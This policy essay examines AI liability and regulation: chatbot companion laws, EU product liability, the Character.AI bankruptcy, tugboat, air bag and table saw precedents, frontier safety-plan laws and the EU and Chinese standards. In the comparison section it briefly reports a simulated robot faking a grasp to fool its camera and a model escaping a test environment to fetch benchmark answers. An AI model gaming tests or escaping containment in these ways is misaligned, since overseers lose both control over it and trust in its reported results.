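Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A plaintiff still has to connect the injury to the violation. Proving that a company had no protocol should be easier than proving that its design was unreasonable, but a weak protocol may satisfy the law. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits that was in an early version of the bill.

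New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, but the state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Illinois went further in a narrower field by banning the use of AI to provide therapy. Another California law, AB 316, stops companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously.

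### The EU's Product Liability Directive

OpenAI and Character.AI have disputed in American courts whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats it as one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and claimants don't have to prove negligence. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

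The plaintiff has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the plaintiff shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Breaching a mandatory safety requirement also creates a presumption of a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

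A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the maker's control, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the maker knew or what its competitors did. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the previous directive in a similar way. A published paper can therefore count as accessible knowledge even if no company has acted on it, unless it was so obscure that a maker could not reasonably have found it. This test is stricter than state-of-the-art rules that are based on established practice.

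However, the defence concerns knowledge of the defect, not of a remedy. A paper showing that chatbots become less safe in long conversations would weaken a company's claim that nobody could have discovered the problem. A paper describing a better crisis detector is more relevant to how much safety the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a new safeguard in a rival's chatbot would not be enough to win a case, though it could help show what was possible.

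Software makers often keep control of a product through updates, so a chatbot company could not rely indefinitely on what researchers knew when it released a model.

### Slow courts and harm without a victim

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the court paused his parents' case. A verdict may therefore concern a product that most people can no longer use. It could still influence newer products, but only if the court explains which safeguard was missing. Garcia's settlement gives other companies no such guidance and binds only the parties to it.

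Damages suits also need someone who can show an injury. Gradual dependence on a chatbot, or a small decline in many people's ability to think for themselves, may never produce a suitable plaintiff. Governments can partly fill this gap. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. They also object to guardrails that are easy to get around and to features that encourage dependence. Florida had brought similar claims in June.

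A state suing over misleading claims doesn't usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death. But this kind of case punishes a company for promising more than its product delivers, so the company could comply by promising less.

### Bankruptcy and insurance

A lawsuit can't collect more money than a company has. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court application quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". So the lawsuits were one cause among several, and the filing doesn't show that they would have ruined a profitable company.

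Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company and makes injured people share what is left with its other creditors. Suppose $30 million remains after legal costs and secured loans, and the company owes $50 million to ordinary creditors and $50 million to injured families. If all rank equally, each receives 30 cents for every dollar owed. The prospect of further claims then has little effect on the company's choices, because all its remaining money already goes to creditors. A co-defendant with more money, such as Google in Garcia, can reduce this problem.

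A chatbot can also stay in use after its maker goes bankrupt. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is to keep running, without the accounts and data of users under 18. Buyers in bankruptcy sales can often avoid taking on the seller's debts, so the families' claims may give the new owner little reason to improve the safeguards, although it would be liable for harm it caused itself.

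Insurance could help compensate victims if the company responsible runs out of money. Insurers could also charge less for a product with tested safeguards, or refuse to cover one without them. Cyber insurers already ask many customers to use more than a password to log in. But insurers find AI hard to price, because they have few past claims and one faulty model could harm thousands of people at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

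An insurance exclusion gives a rich company more reason to prevent harm, because it has to pay for the harm itself, but a poor company may simply leave its victims unpaid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly whether to allow these exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's many contributors work for a company that insures AI and would benefit from such a requirement. The requirement would still leave out companion apps with no government customers, and Character.AI was one of these.

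## Radios, air bags and table saws: how other industries were made to use known safety devices

Courts and governments dealt with unused safety devices long before the first lawsuits over chatbots. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios. The US government took almost 30 years to get air bags into every new car. The US product safety regulator spent 14 years on a rule for table saws and then dropped it.

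### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose headed north from Virginia, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge before New York. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank after the tugs had rescued its crew.

Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had received weather forecasts by radio, and the trial judge found that they would not have stopped without those forecasts (Coxe, 1931, *The T.J. Hooper*). The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but these belonged to the captains and barely worked. One of the two captains said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts, and the other said he quite likely would have.

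No statute required tugs like these to carry a radio. Coxe held that the owner had a duty to supply one anyway, because radio use was almost universal. One witness had estimated that 90 percent of coastal tugs used them.

On appeal, Judge Learned Hand upheld the result for a different reason (*The T. J. Hooper*, Hand 1932). He saw no general custom of supplying radios, since only one company did so and the others left it to their crews. But he held that common practice did not settle the matter, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (reprinted in Whitney's abridged *The T.J. Hooper*). Some precautions, he wrote, are so important that they are required even if everyone omits them. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable.

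That passage goes further than the case required. Some tugs had radios, and Hand said this was enough to decide that the owners of tugs without them had been too slack. A plaintiff suing a company for omitting a technique that nobody uses can rely on Hand's reasoning, but not on the facts of the case.

Courts have cited the ruling in about 250 later cases but have not always applied it broadly. In one decision, excerpted by the legal database vLex, the court said that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology has made that custom negligent. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally let the profession's customs set the standard. Hand himself wrote that common practice is usually reasonable.

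The evidence of causation was also unusually good, because three captains on the same route had heard the forecasts and escaped the storm. A family suing over a chatbot has no such comparison to offer.

### Air bags

In 1967, the US Department of Transportation required seat belts in all new cars, under a rule called Standard 208. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to air bags and automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. Both are passive restraints, meaning they protect people without any action on their part. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court counted about 60 official notices in the dispute that followed.

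| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The department proposes passive restraints |
| 1972 | It requires them in cars built after August 1975 |
| 1976 | A new transportation secretary suspends the requirement, expecting public resistance |
| 1977 | The next secretary restores it, with all cars to comply by model year 1984 |
| 1981 | The road safety agency rescinds it under a new administration |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the agency's reasons |
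| 1984 | The department issues a new rule |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags |

An unpopular safeguard caused part of the delay. Until the 1975 deadline, carmakers could instead install a device that stopped the engine from starting unless people had fastened their seat belts. Most planned to install the device in their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Congress banned the government from requiring it and gave itself a veto over future rules that called for anything other than belts.

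The 1977 rule was a performance standard that let each carmaker choose between air bags and automatic belts. The agency expected air bags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent. People could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached, and the agency had approved this design at a manufacturer's request. It then concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it withdrew the whole requirement.

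State Farm, an insurance company that had to pay for crash injuries, went to court. All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring air bags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since a person who reattached one would be protected on every trip until someone detached it again. The Court told the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons for its decision, but did not order it to require air bags.

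The 1984 rule required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a Department of Justice court filing. Carmakers could still choose the type of restraint, and many again chose automatic belts. In 1991, Congress passed a law ending that choice, which required front air bags in all new cars by September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

In 1977 the agency predicted that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It later estimated that front air bags saved about 50,000 lives from 1987 to 2017, or roughly 1,600 a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the forecast included automatic belts, assumed that every car had a passive restraint, and was made when few Americans wore ordinary belts.

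Early air bags also killed people. The agency attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to the inflation of air bags. Many of the dead were children, and short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk. The government's crash test used a dummy the size of an average man, sometimes without a seat belt, so carmakers designed bags that inflated hard enough to stop him. In 1997 the government made it easier to use less forceful bags, and in 2000 it added tests with dummies representing small women and children.

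### Table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, which puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so touching the blade changes the signal and triggers a brake. The blade stops almost at once and drops below the table, and the user usually gets a shallow cut.

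Gass showed the system to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. None adopted it, so Gass and his partners began selling their own saws.

In April 2005, Carlos Osorio was installing floors in Massachusetts when his hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw. His employer had bought the saw for $179. Osorio sued, and Gass testified as an expert that SawStop would have added less than $150 to the price. The jury found Osorio 35 percent at fault but awarded him the full $1.5 million, because it had also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty.

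Ryobi appealed, arguing that the brake would have made a cheap, portable saw heavier and more expensive. The appeals court upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011). Under Massachusetts law, a jury may weigh a design's danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one, and it may find a design defective even if nobody in the industry uses the alternative.

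Osorio also alleged that manufacturers had an understanding not to adopt SawStop, because if one did, the others would be easier to sue. The court did not decide whether this was true, but the whole industry does have a reason to hold back. Hand had treated the tugs that carried radios as evidence against those that did not, so a company that adopts a safeguard first can create evidence against its rivals.

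One verdict was not enough to change the industry. The manufacturers' trade group estimated that redesigning saws and retooling factories would cost each company $2 million to $10 million, more than Osorio's award. Gass said tooling cost SawStop $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first small one.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household products, received a petition from Gass and his partners in 2003. It began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and published a revised version, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (CPSC, 2023). The rule would have allowed a cut at most 3.5 millimetres deep when an artificial finger moved into the blade at one metre per second. This would keep most wounds shallow enough to heal without complications. In earlier tests, SawStop's cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep.

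CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused about 49,000 medically treated injuries in 2017, about 9 percent of them amputations. The total cost, including pain and lost work, was almost $4 billion. An industry standard had required better blade guards since 2010, but emergency departments still treated about 30,000 people a year up to 2021. Users often take the guards off to see the blade or make certain cuts.

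For the smallest type of saw, CPSC expected the rule to prevent about $3,150 of harm over a saw's ten-year life and raise its price by $285 to $700. That price increase is well above the figure Gass gave in court. CPSC based much of the $3,150 on what juries award for pain and suffering. If those awards make up the same share of the harm for small saws as for all saws, leaving them out reduces the benefit to roughly $980, which is still more than the price increase.

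Buyers could already pay extra for a safer saw, and most commenters on the 2017 proposal, including some SawStop owners, wanted to keep that choice. But the buyer is not always the person at risk, as in Osorio's case.

Patents were a stronger objection. CPSC's rule did not specify a mechanism, but most manufacturers might have needed a licence from SawStop to comply. Bosch had developed a rival saw that performed about as well as SawStop's in CPSC's tests, but in January 2017 a US trade agency banned its import because it infringed two SawStop patents. One other company sold a different system, on a saw that cost more than $25,000. CPSC hoped that a three-year transition would encourage new designs. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all small saw makers would leave the market.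 That year, SawStop offered to give up a key patent once a rule took effect.

In December 2023, Feldman complained in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule* that information about the patents had only recently entered the record. In May 2025, the government removed all three Democratic commissioners (Keller and Heckman, *CPSC withdraws lithium ion battery rulemaking*). That August, with Feldman as acting chairman, the CPSC announced it was dropping the saw rule and several others. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), the agency objected to rules that raise costs, limit choice or reduce competition. Consumer advocates predicted more amputations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*.

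The withdrawal became official on 29 September 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that CPSC will have to publish a new proposal if it wants to try again. The only reason it gives is that the agency no longer intends to finish the rule. The air bag agency could not drop its requirement so easily, because the Supreme Court required a fuller explanation for revoking a rule than for not issuing one.

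### The Red Flag Acts

Britain had the opposite problem, a safety rule that lasted too long. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of each one. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains that Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing up to 14 tons. These had caused fatal accidents, and legislators feared they would frighten horses. Coach operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business to the new vehicles, had also lobbied for limits.

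By the 1890s, the same law applied to motor cars weighing about a ton. Parliament had stopped requiring a flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk in front of the vehicle. In 1896 it removed that requirement for light vehicles and raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour.

Many commentators have blamed the Acts for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars, although *Boiler Wrecks* does not try to prove this. The Acts required one specific precaution for every vehicle, whatever its weight or brakes. A rule about stopping distance would have adapted better to lighter cars.

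### How far the comparison with AI holds

A saw brake responds to the same physics every time. CPSC found that the depth of the cut rose in proportion to the speed of the artificial finger, so it needed to test only one speed. An AI filter, however, may face people who keep looking for a request that the test did not include. A model can also behave well in a test for the wrong reason. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to pick up an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

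Some people disabled the older safeguards by detaching automatic seat belts or removing blade guards, much as people can run an open-weight model without its filters. But they mostly put themselves at risk, while someone who removes a filter against weapons misuse can endanger strangers.

Regulators could also count injuries from saws and cars. Emergency department records showed the CPSC that new blade guards had not reduced injuries, and crash records revealed deaths caused by air bags. Regulators have no comparable count for many AI harms, and for a rare disaster the count may stay at zero until the first one happens. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a safeguard halves that chance. Ten disaster-free years would have a probability of about 90 percent without the safeguard and 95 percent with it, so they would provide very little evidence about whether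 it worked.

Korzekwa also points out that product rules usually focus on what happens after release, while an advanced AI system could cause harm during development. Moonshot's model K3 escaped from a test environment in 2026, though only to look up a benchmark's answers. Korzekwa accepts that product-style rules may be useful alongside other kinds of rules. They fit best where a company controls the product and outsiders can count its failures, as with an image generator that digitally undresses people.

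AI products also change much faster than table saws. A small table saw lasts about ten years and a large one about 24, so a rule that takes several years to write can still fit the saws on sale. Osorio's case took more than six years from the accident to the appeal ruling, while OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after launching it. Legislatures can sometimes act faster than courts. The EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools took effect 11 months after the Grok scandal.

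A law passed quickly can still become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Boiler Wrecks* notes that a few months later the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 outscored recent leading models on one test of general ability, though training it took only about 3 percent of the bill's computation threshold. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to keep updating the tests.

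## Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety plans

Lawmakers can keep a rule from going out of date by leaving its details to the companies it covers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its plan. None of the three laws specifies a safeguard that the plan must contain. The EU expects more of developers but also leaves most choices to them.

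### The promises of 2023

Before any of these laws existed, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included searching models for weaknesses before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and marking AI-generated audio and images. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

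Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

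The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 for the September group. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.

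A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect the first companies to sign scored well because their business practices already matched the commitments more closely.

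The average score for marking AI content was 92 percent, partly because half of the companies made no sound or image models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. The commitment did not mention text, so OpenAI could keep its text watermark out of ChatGPT without breaking its promise.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

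The plan must describe the company's approach to ten topics, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These include deciding when a model's abilities have become dangerous, reducing the resulting risk, using outside testers, and protecting model weights. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its plan.

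SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Classifiers against weapons misuse are therefore relevant to a plan for such risks, but suicide safeguards and filters against sexual deepfakes are not, however many people those harms affect in total.

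A company must write about the ten topics, but they don't require it to take any particular action. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and asks developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. New York and Illinois copied most of the law, including the thresholds and the ten topics.

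| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to have a plan | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
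| Requires a particular safeguard | No | No | No |
| Requires safeguards to be adequate | No | No | No |

New York came close to requiring adequate safeguards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to use "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have banned the release of a model that would create such a risk, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers could have chosen their own methods, but the state could have argued in court that those methods were inadequate.

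Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the duty to use appropriate safeguards nor the ban. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and says the sponsors wanted stronger rules. New York also created an office that can write further rules, but the additional requirements mentioned in the law concern reporting and publication.

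Lawmakers also weakened California's bill before passing it, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the strictest state bills failed, while the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law.

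Writing existing practice into law still has some value, because a company could ignore a voluntary plan without paying a fine. Under the state laws, a company that breaks its own plan commits a violation even if nobody gets hurt.

### The incentive to promise less

Holding developers to their own safety plans gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because specific promises are easier to break. Suppose one developer's plan promises that a biology filter will check every conversation, while another's promises "safeguards proportionate to the risk". If both leave the filter off for some contractors for eleven months, as Anthropic did, the first has broken its plan and could face a fine, while the second can argue that it complied. New York requires the plan to describe the company's methods "in detail", which may help a little.

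The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company required to have a plan. The developer in the earlier example, whose two classifiers cost $23.7 million a year to run, would spend that much on them in about 15 days. A state might find several violations at once, and a company publicly found to have broken its safety plan could lose customers. But a developer that considered only the fine would often save money by turning its classifiers off.

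### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. These risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, as well as weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

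In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. This code is separate from the one on marking AI content. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also relies on a plan written by the company. The plan must divide each risk into levels, describe the safeguards each level requires, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next level. Before selling a model, the company identifies and analyses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

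The company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, but it has to justify that definition and report to the Commission's AI Office. This is stricter than the American laws, which a company can satisfy by following a plan that tolerates a great deal of risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the code's examples of safeguards. A developer can filter training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, or train the model to refuse some requests. It can also limit early access to vetted users, or withhold the weights. For AI agents, the examples include ways to make them identifiable, though few agent products did this in 2025. Other examples, such as mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, are still far from practical.

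A signatory doesn't have to use any particular item on this list, but its safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. For example, if a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, a developer that released its weights with only refusal training would have to explain why a short round of fine-tuning wouldn't undo the protection. Filtering the training data would be a better safeguard, so the code could in practice make filtering necessary.

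AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is less hopeful about existing law and states that no law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This is true of the three state laws but too sweeping for the EU, where the Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risks. How much the EU requirement achieves will depend on how strictly the AI Office judges the companies' definitions of acceptable risk.

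### What counts as state of the art

A newly published technique matters more under the EU code than under the American laws, because the code's signatories promise to keep their plans "state-of-the-art". They also accept that suitable safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted by METR, 2025, a non-profit that tests AI models), so a method can qualify before most companies use it.

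The Commission gave "state of the art" a narrower meaning in 2023, when it asked European standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems. In that request, the term means what practitioners accept as good practice on the basis of established findings. It need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental or the technology is immature.

The two meanings can lead to different results for the same technique. Suppose a university team publishes a probe that detects questions about biological weapons, but has tested it on only one small open-weight model. A standards committee could leave it out as experimental. A developer that has signed the code would have more reason to examine it, but could still reply that nobody has shown it works on a large model under attack. If a rival then runs the probe on millions of real conversations and publishes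 the error rates and costs, as Anthropic did, the probe becomes much harder to dismiss under either meaning.

Publication alone will therefore rarely oblige developers to adopt a technique, but one company's successful use of it may put pressure on the others, as with table saws. This could also discourage developers from publishing good results if they don't want regulators to expect the same safeguard in all their products.

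If a developer can show that another approach is at least as safe and more efficient, the code treats that approach as an advance in the state of the art. Under such a rule, Anthropic could replace its two classifiers with a probe and a classifier. A law that specified the older design would have been an obstacle to that change.

The code also applies to models rather than whole AI systems. CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection, is software that surrounds a model, so the code is less likely to require it even if researchers make it more practical. When assessing risks, a developer must still consider the software that others will foreseeably build around its model.

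### Plans that became weaker

A law that makes a company follow its plan gives limited protection if the company can rewrite the plan. Under all three state laws, a developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers went back on or worked around its safety commitments within two years.

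Some plans include terms that let the developer weaken its safeguards later. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. People often call this a marginal-risk clause, because it concerns the risk that one more model adds to the existing risk.

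In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its earlier policy was unusual because it could have required the company to stop even if its competitors did not.

The argument for both changes is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a rival has already released an unprotected model, an attacker can use that model instead. As in the two-company example, a developer that pauses alone also loses customers and researchers to companies that may be less careful. It also has less influence over how the technology develops.

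Critics reply that a promise matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

Marginal-risk clauses can also leave most of a danger in place when several companies use them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 percentage point. A second unprotected model adds only 0.1 points, because attackers already have the first. Each company can then correctly say that restoring its own safeguards would lower the risk by just 0.1 points, but if both restored them, the risk would fall by 1.1 points.

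A company that uses such a clause is still following its plan, so it would probably not violate the state laws. The EU code gives a regulator more grounds to act, because its test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. A developer could argue that its model adds little to the existing danger. The AI Office could answer that a rival's failure doesn't make a dangerous model acceptable, and that the Office can also act against the rival if the rival sells in the EU.

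### Who checks

The public can compare a company's plan with the reports it publishes about each model. The comparison is useful only if both are specific, but the state laws let companies remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

Employees can see much more than the public. California, Illinois, New York and the EU all have some protection for whistleblowers, though CSIS lists New York's RAISE Act as an exception among the frameworks it compared because the act has no whistleblower section of its own. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish safety staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for a fine,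 so an outside researcher who finds a broken promise has to persuade that office to act.

The EU can request information and access to models, and its power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office needed many more skilled staff. They called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring so that it could compete with AI companies for staff.

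Illinois relies on private auditors to check developers every year, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the yearly audit as a significant step beyond California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, and then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

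The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describes any important departures from it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits test companies against their own standards. An auditor could discover that a filter required by the plan was off for eleven months, but if the plan never mentioned a filter, its absence would not be a violation.

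Anthropic and OpenAI started more intensive outside checks before any law required them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

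OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People with this kind of access can check things that don't appear in a published plan, such as whether all traffic passes through a filter or whether managers ignored a warning before a launch. But METR can only report what it finds, while a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change its behaviour. A company can also decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, which may make an assessor more cautious about criticising the company.

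### Flexibility against self-chosen standards

The best argument for letting developers write their own plans is that they know their models better than legislators do and that safety methods change quickly. Anthropic, for example, redesigned its weapons classifiers within about a year, faster than a legislature could have rewritten a detailed rule.

Published plans can also help companies and governments learn from each other. Each plan under the state laws must describe how the developer takes account of standards and industry best practice, so when one company uses a good method, others have reason to explain whether they use it too. New York's new office will publish yearly reports from 2028 on serious incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in January 2027, so there is little public evidence yet on whether its law has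 prevented any.

The state laws are best suited to stopping a company from quietly dropping a safeguard it has promised to use. They do much less to make a company adopt a technique it never wanted. A developer whose plan doesn't include filtering dangerous biology out of its training data can skip this step and still pass an audit in Illinois.

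## Rules in which the government sets the safety standard

A government can decide how safe an AI product must be, instead of holding each developer to the developer's own plan. China already does this with numerical tests for chatbots. In the United States, three bills to create a federal AI regulator were before Congress in early December 2026. The Trump administration had meanwhile been holding back some models without publishing a standard for them to meet.

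### China's tests for chatbots

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on a technical document that a standards committee issued in February 2024. The standard lists 31 types of risk, including terrorist propaganda, discrimination, privacy breaches and copyright infringement.

The "T" in the name means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to assess any public AI service that could influence public opinion and register it with the authorities. The standard lists registration as one of its uses, so a company that ignored the standard would probably struggle to get its chatbot registered.

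The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
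| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

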